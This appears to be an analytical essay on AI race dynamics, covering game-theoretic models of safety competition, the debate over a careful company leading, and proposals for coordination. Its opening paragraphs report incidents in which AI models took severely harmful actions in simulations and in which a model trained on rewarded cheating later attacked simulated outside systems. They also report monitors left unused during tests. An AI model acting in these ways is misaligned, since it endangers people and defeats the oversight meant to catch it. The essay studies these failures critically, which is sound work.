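The models' behaviour fits the second reading. Anthropic searched its training for a single cause of its models' biased reasoning and did not find one. Its checks before release had given no sign of misalignment this severe. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models still did so about 30 per cent of the time. When Anthropic deliberately trained a model on exercises that rewarded cheating, the model later attacked simulated outside systems. This suggests that faulty exercises are part of the cause, but the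 company had already spent months trying to remove them, so it is not clear that more concern would have been enough.

The conditions that let the models do harm fit the first reading much better. OpenAI had monitors and didn't run them on its most dangerous tests. Anthropic didn't make sure a sealed test was sealed. Alerts reached people who let the tests go on. Preventing these failures didn't require a theory of alignment, and both companies had closed many of the gaps within about six weeks, so they could have done so earlier. They had not seriously expected their own tests to hurt anyone, and they don't seem to have weighed these precautions and rejected them as too expensive. Yudkowsky's confession that he had once accepted the danger without emotionally believing in it describes their state of mind well.

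Disclosure counts in the companies' favour, but it makes comparisons between them unreliable. Suppose two developers each have ten incidents, and one finds and publishes eight while the other finds and publishes one. The careless developer will look eight times as safe. If the public punishes every admission, companies will also learn to search less thoroughly. Reporting duties in state law reduce this temptation, but incidents that a company never looks for will still go unreported.

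The next incidents will be more revealing than those of 2026, because after October no frontier developer can say that it had not thought of its own tests as dangerous, as it could until July.

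## Why teams that see the danger go on building

People at the frontier developers who believe that AI could kill everyone might keep making it more capable for at least five reasons. They may accept intellectually that AI is dangerous without feeling it, as Yudkowsky said of his younger self and Coxon said of many people at OpenAI. They may feel the danger but still think that a careful company should lead the field. Money and status may have distorted their judgement. They may be careful themselves but work for an organisation that is not. Or they may have decided that the benefits of AI outweigh the risk.

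More than one of these explanations can be true of the same company or person. Seeing what they did if they had a secure lead, or if rivals offered to slow down, would help to tell the explanations apart.

| Explanation | With a secure lead, the company would | If its rivals offered to slow down, it would |
|---|---|---|
| The danger doesn't feel real | Carry on, or use the lead to sell more | See little need for a deal |
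| A careful company should lead | Slow down and spend the lead on safety | Agree, and accept strict checks |
| Money and status bend judgement | Find reasons why the lead isn't secure | Agree on terms that favour it |
| Careful staff, careless organisation | Carry on over the objections of its staff | Hesitate, while its staff welcomed the deal |
| The benefits outweigh the risk | Carry on at much the same speed | Refuse, or accept only a short delay |

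No company has yet faced either test cleanly, so most of the evidence is indirect.

### A race in which everyone understands the danger

Competition can make AI dangerous even if every team knows exactly how large the risk is. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, showed this with a small mathematical model, which a journal published in 2016. It works as follows:

- There are *n* teams. Each has a level of skill, which is a random number between 0 and *μ*.
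- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is its skill minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* is its "enmity". At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

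Suppose first that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to it and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so the cut brings an expected gain of *εse*/*μ*. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster, but this matters only if the team wins, so the expected cost is *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

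*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

When more teams compete, each is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to cause the disaster. But a small cut in safety still raises its chance of winning by the same amount. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, two teams choose complete safety. Five teams choose a safety of 0.4, which means a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

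Now suppose that everyone can see everyone's skill, and that the best team leads the second by Δ. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level Δ below the leader's. Winning that way is worth *s* − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). It will be tempted to overtake whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader has to bring its own safety down to

*s* = Δ / *e*

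With *e* = 0.5, a leader who is ahead by 0.5 can maintain complete safety without losing the race. One who is ahead by only 0.1 can maintain a safety level of just 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. Knowledge is dangerous here because a close second knows exactly how much it would have to cut safety to win, and the leader knows that it knows.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the case in which each team knows only its own skill. The table shows the chance of disaster from their formulas for *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5.

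| Teams | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams mean more danger, with one exception. If teams know only their own skill, the weak ones take the most risks, and a larger field makes a weak team less likely to win. When skill matters much more than corner-cutting, this effect is strong enough that adding teams reduces the risk. With *μ* = 6 and the same enmity, the risk falls from 2.1 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five.

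### What the result depends on

In the model, the danger disappears if the teams don't much mind losing. With *μ* = 1 and five teams that know nobody's skill, any enmity up to 0.2 leads to complete safety. This makes it harder to use the model to explain what the companies do, because a person who thinks a disaster means human extinction should find a rival's safe success far less bad. Someone at an American company might disagree about a Chinese victory if they thought it would mean permanent tyranny. But it is hard to see why someone at OpenAI would mind a safe AI built by Anthropic that much, except out of concern for money and status. They may also not expect the rival's AI to be safe, but the model leaves this out because all its teams choose their safety by the same rule.

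Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the first powerful AI decides the whole outcome, that only the winning team can cause a disaster, and that less safety always means more speed. The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence against the second assumption, because it happened before any team had won. If losing teams can cause disasters too, extra teams are more dangerous than the formulas imply.

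*To regulate or not* (2019), a later model of the race, adds another reason to worry about the number of teams. The more teams there are, the more likely it is that at least one ignores safety, and that team then wins. Regulation is therefore needed in a wider range of conditions.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety once and can't react to one another. The most important change in later work is to let teams adjust over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed whenever they like. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace, and both firms are in danger whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of it. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, permanent racing isn't stable, and each firm can hold back because it expects the other to do the same. At levels in between, either outcome is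 possible, and which one occurs depends heavily on what the firms expect of each other.

But the danger must be very high before firms that care only about profit will slow down. In the simplest version of the model, two tied firms both do better by slowing down only if the rate of disaster is greater than the extra growth in profits that racing brings. If racing made profits grow 40 percentage points a year faster, for example, the two firms would prefer to race unless the chance of a disaster within a year exceeded about one in three. Such firms count only their own lost future profits as the harm from a disaster, however many people die. Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint becomes easier if the firms also care about what everyone else would lose.

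Knowing a rival's progress also has a different effect once firms can react to each other. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide a new model for a while, because it can build a lead before its rival responds. A team that knows its rival's progress can see how much safety it must give up to win, as in the one-off race, but in a continuing race it can also see whether the rival is keeping their bargain. The companies are now in a continuing race, so openness probably helps, at least where they have a bargain.

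People behave somewhat as these models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had volunteers play a simple race game. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind or when their opponent had already chosen it, and a general taste for risk did not explain their choices. But the risk in the game fell on individual players, and people may act differently when a mistake would kill everyone.

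### How much of the speed comes from competition?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to measure the effect by modeling three companies as they progress from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this takes 18 months if the companies race and 69 months if they follow a common rule that serves their joint interests.

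Most of the racing scenario's numbers, including a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan treats them as illustrations. At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly dangers over the whole period) by 0.083. A company that saw no prize in finishing first should accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.0075. Gan attributes the difference to competition for the prize.

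That is reasonable within the model, but Gan chose the strength of the competition to produce the assumed speed, and other explanations would account for that speed equally well. On the same numbers, a company would go just as fast without any prize if it thought the danger was about an eleventh of its true size, or if it was so eager for the benefits that it counted each month of waiting as a loss of 2.8 per cent, rather than the 0.25 per cent Gan assumes. So the calculation shows only how strong competition would have to be to explain the pace by itself.

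### When does a careful entrant help?

Suppose that a rival building alone would bring a 20 per cent risk of disaster. A careful company then enters the field. The rival hurries, which raises its risk to 25 per cent. The careful company's own risk is 15 per cent, and each has an even chance of winning. These numbers are invented. The total risk is now

0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 15% = 20%

so the careful company has changed nothing, although it is much safer than its rival.

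In general, let *r* be the risk if the rival builds alone, *d* the amount that the race adds to the rival's risk, *c* the careful company's own risk and *p* its chance of winning. Its entry lowers the total risk only if

*p*(*r* + *d* − *c*) > *d*

In the example, *p* has to be more than one half. The table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
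| The race raises the rival's risk only to 22% | 18.5% |
| The careful company wins 70% of the time | 18% |
| The careful company's own risk is really 20% | 22.5% |

The last row is the worrying one because the company, though still safer than its hurried rival, overrates its own care by five percentage points. It therefore makes everyone less safe while believing it does no harm.

The second and third rows also conflict. To improve its chance of winning, a company has to go faster, which will probably make its rival hurry more.

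### The case for a careful company in front

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic has looked for a middle way by trying to show that a careful company can succeed commercially, so that others will compete on safety. Amodei calls this a "race to the top".

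He took a similar position in a second essay on 30 November. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes him as calling stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes it is possible to build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

The blogger Scott Alexander has defended the strategy from outside the companies, in response to people who want worried employees to resign and worried companies to stop at once, whether or not anyone joins them. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he says his first choice is a pause that everyone agrees on, including governments. His second is a pause among the companies that care most about alignment. He would have those companies race ahead only if both fail. They would then use their lead to make the AI safe and release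 it "at the last possible moment" before less careful companies catch up.

In *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026), the economics writer Nicholas Decker argues that because monitoring and delays cost money, a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. Like Anthropic, he argues that a company that pauses alone can make everyone less safe. Mechanize, the company that Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.

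There is some support for this. The companies with the strongest models also have the best safety grades, and OpenAI was able to hold back its largest training run for more than a month. But a lead helps only if it lasts longer than the safety work takes. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models finally give researchers something realistic to study. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks the work will take many years and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. If Lifland is right, a careful company will use up its lead and then face the same choice as before, with more powerful AI.

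### Every entrant can say the same

In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik Buterin, 2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, compares Alexander's last resort with a jingoistic post by an American entrepreneur. The first is thoughtful and the second domineering, but he thinks they are functionally the same plan: AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, so we should build it first.

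Alexander's defenders can reply that the plan may be right for a company that really is more careful and wrong for one that only thinks it is. That is true, and the result of the worked example depends on *c*, but each company estimates its own *c*. Suppose two companies each put their own risk at 15 per cent and the other's at 25, and each expects to win 60 per cent of the time. Each calculates a total risk of 19 per cent, slightly below the 20 per cent from a single builder. But their estimated chances of winning add up to 120 per cent, so they cannot both be right, and if both are as hurried as the other believes, the total risk is actually 25 per cent.

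Something like this has already happened. Legg gave a version of the argument in 2008, before he co-founded DeepMind, and Amodei gives one today for a company that competes with it. Even honest caution doesn't solve the problem. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that people trying to act responsibly will still disagree about what is safe. If any one of them can go ahead alone, the most optimistic will determine how fast everyone moves.

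### Does a careful company speed up the race?

Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, quit in the summer of 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the company made the world better off. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), he argues that Anthropic has sped up the race in several ways. It has advanced the frontier, it has put pressure on OpenAI and Google to focus on AI that improves itself, and Chinese companies have trained their own models on its models' answers, a technique called distillation.

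He describes how Anthropic's strategy changed. The company was at first unsure whether to do capability research at all. Later it planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and over time it came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. At each step there was a case for keeping the more careful company ahead, and he was disturbed by how much it took to justify any decision that might let Anthropic fall behind.

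The usual reply is that the others would have raced anyway, and Gan's model partly supports this. In the model, when one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so the industry gets much less of the benefit than it would from a common rule. But they do slow down somewhat, which goes against the idea that a careless rival would take the careful company's place.

Companies have options besides racing and leaving the field. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one company stop its capability research, move those staff to alignment and products, and start again if nobody follows. The company would lose some of its lead but stay in the race, and it would learn whether its rivals meant what they said about wanting to slow down. Irving doesn't think it would be any easier to get companies to promise to pause if others do. They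 would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals were doing, which companies seldom do.

*Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the burden of proof on the builders, who need "a damn good reason" to go on making something that might kill everyone. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (Soares, 2026), Nate Soares says he isn't sure whether being able to build such a technology more safely than the competition makes it moral to build it. He is sure that if you do, you must also "do everything in your power to *change the circumstances*". This standard is useful because outsiders can check it. A company that races only because it has to should put a great deal of effort into ending the race.

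### Who judges the careful company?

Amodei has listed AI companies among the dangers of AI, after authoritarian governments. According to Axios, he admitted that this was "somewhat awkward to say" as the head of one. But his argument for leading the race depends on his own company being an exception, or at least less dangerous than the rest.

Zarkesh thinks this gives Anthropic a reason to think badly of its competitors. If OpenAI turned out to be nearly as careful, there would be much less to gain from beating it, and Anthropic's staff would have to consider whether their work had done harm. The thought that his own work might have done harm deeply unsettled him, and he recognised how much he had been rationalising only after he left. The same bias could make it harder for companies to agree on a slowdown, which requires some trust between them.

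This is one person's account, and people who leave a company also have reasons to see their decision as right. But he writes warmly about his former colleagues, and he gives Anthropic a good deal of credit for delaying its next frontier pretraining run and moving a substantial number of capability researchers to safety. Those are real sacrifices, and we would expect them from a company that wants to lead for the sake of safety.

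Money's influence is harder to establish because it rarely leaves evidence. Quartz summarised Amodei's view in January as that the prize is so tempting that nobody in the race can be trusted to slow it down. Dave Karpf, who has long studied the manifestos of technology executives, applies this to Amodei himself in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions. "He is not worried enough to delay going public," he writes. He also says that all of Amodei's proposals for slowing AI would benefit Anthropic.

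Going public is weak evidence either way, since a company that wants to lead for good reasons also needs capital. Karpf's point about the proposals is stronger. Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company and wants governments to require the same of its rivals, but that rule would require Anthropic to do little more than it has already promised. A proposal that left Anthropic worse off than its competitors would be much better evidence that money hasn't biased its judgement.

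The pressure extends beyond the companies' own shareholders. According to Axios, roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market in July was tied to expectations about AI, so a slowdown would hurt many people who have never thought about alignment.

### Would they build without rivals?

Some builders would want to go ahead even if they had no competitors. Amodei, for example, calls stopping "undesirable" as well as "infeasible". He writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, which makes the harm of delay very concrete to him.

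*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) goes much further, arguing that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. The post changes the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to "if no one builds it, everyone dies". It also argues that a pause would scare off investors, and that AI progress would be very hard to restart without their money.

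This is a serious argument, and a rough calculation can test it. About 60 million people die each year, around 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. Suppose a safe superintelligence would prevent nearly all those deaths. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Amodei has put the chance of things going very badly at 25 per cent and thinks a year or two of extra work could greatly reduce the danger. Given those beliefs, the benefits of AI are a strong reason to build it eventually, but they are a poor reason to build it this year.

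The benefits justify speed only for someone who thinks the risk is already small or that waiting won't reduce it. Decker is closer to this position, since he sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. Someone who holds that view and builds quickly disagrees about the size of the danger rather than ignoring it, so the argument with him should be about the evidence for how large it is.

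### Can responsible employees make an irresponsible company?

A company might take risks that nearly everyone who works there would reject. Suppose it can release a model now, with a 5 per cent chance that everyone dies, or wait a year, with a 10 per cent chance of bankruptcy. In purely financial terms, the company loses everything in either disaster, so it should take the smaller risk and release the model. The employees would much rather lose their jobs than their lives, so they should want to wait.

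The company could still end up releasing the model. It can pay people enough to overcome their doubts, or hire people who don't think much about the danger or are too shy to object. It can also divide the work so that few people see the whole risk. An engineer who refuses to help with a training run can expect to lose her job and be replaced, which would delay the company by only a few weeks. If half the engineers refused together, the run would stop, but each of them would have to trust the others to refuse too.

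This can happen without anyone planning it, because companies whose habits help them make money tend to outlast those without such habits. Parts of the record fit this argument well, such as the requests for computing power that OpenAI turned down and the warnings in June that never reached anyone who understood them.

One objection is that a company seldom needs to overrule its staff, because most people have no firm beliefs about where their work is leading. They care about their pay, their colleagues and their families. A company that grows as fast as OpenAI also takes in whole groups of people with habits from elsewhere, and keeping them all worried about the same thing would take constant effort. This is probably true, but it doesn't explain why a company that began with many worried people no longer seems full of them. The worried people often left because they felt sidelined, and dismissals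 were rare, at least before October 2026. If such people keep leaving, the company ends up with much the same staff as if it had refused to hire them.

Another objection is that many employees agree with the strategy. They think their company will use its power better than whoever would replace it, so they aren't acting against their own judgement. Hiring can't be the explanation at Anthropic, which actively recruits people who fear AI. Joe Carlsmith, for example, spent years studying the risks of advanced AI at Open Philanthropy before he joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character (*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith, 2025). The objection is a good one for Anthropic, but it raises the problem of self-judgement again, because employees at several competing companies can't all be right that theirs is the best one to win.

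The argument is also hard to refute. If a study found no bias in hiring, someone could always suggest a subtler mechanism, such as "culture fit". A better test would be a secret ballot asking a company's staff whether they would support a six-month delay to the next large training run if it cost them a tenth of their shares. If most said yes and the company went ahead, the organisation would be less careful than its people. If most said no, one of the other explanations would have to be right.

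### What an agreement to slow down would change

If the companies race mainly because they fear each other, a speed limit that binds them all would greatly reduce the danger. In Gan's illustrative model, such a limit lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 4 per cent. Requiring every company to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, with no limit on speed, lowers it only to 54 per cent. The White House Accord sets no speed limit, so in the model it doesn't slow the race.

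The companies want a common rule with neutral, government-backed checks, Fortune (2026) reported. In June, the same week Anthropic called for a pause mechanism, OpenAI insisted that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how Amodei's second essay goes further and proposes a legal limit on how fast AI can improve itself. In November, OpenAI published how well its base models predict text, information that companies normally guard closely. Zarkesh calls this "a true olive branch", since OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate.

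He also warns that OpenAI may prefer a speed limit based on that measure because it would suit OpenAI. If money and status keep the companies building, they will bargain this way over every definition, and an agreement will be only as strict as the least willing company allows. Sharing the profits might help more. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies this remedy using Armstrong and colleagues' model. A company that receives part of the winner's profits has less reason to mind losing, which lowers *e*. With five teams that don't know their own or each other's skill and *μ* = 1, lowering *e* from 0.5 to 0.25 cuts the risk from 60 to 20 per cent.

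If the danger doesn't feel real to the people in charge, they could keep to a speed limit on AI development but use the extra time to improve their products rather than to do alignment research. An agreement would then have to specify the safety work as well as the speed, and outsiders would have to check both.

Those outsiders would matter even more where the staff are careful but the organisation isn't, because they could act on warnings that managers ignored. Karpf doubts that evaluators stationed inside a company can do this. If they earn a fifth of what the employees around them earn, he expects them to end up applying for jobs at the company. He points out that supervisors inside banks have power only because the government requires the banks to accept them.

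Coordination would do least to persuade people who think the benefits outweigh the risk. They would build even without rivals, so a promise from their rivals to stop gives them no reason to do the same. A government could still force them to slow down, but it would first have to decide that they are wrong about the risk.
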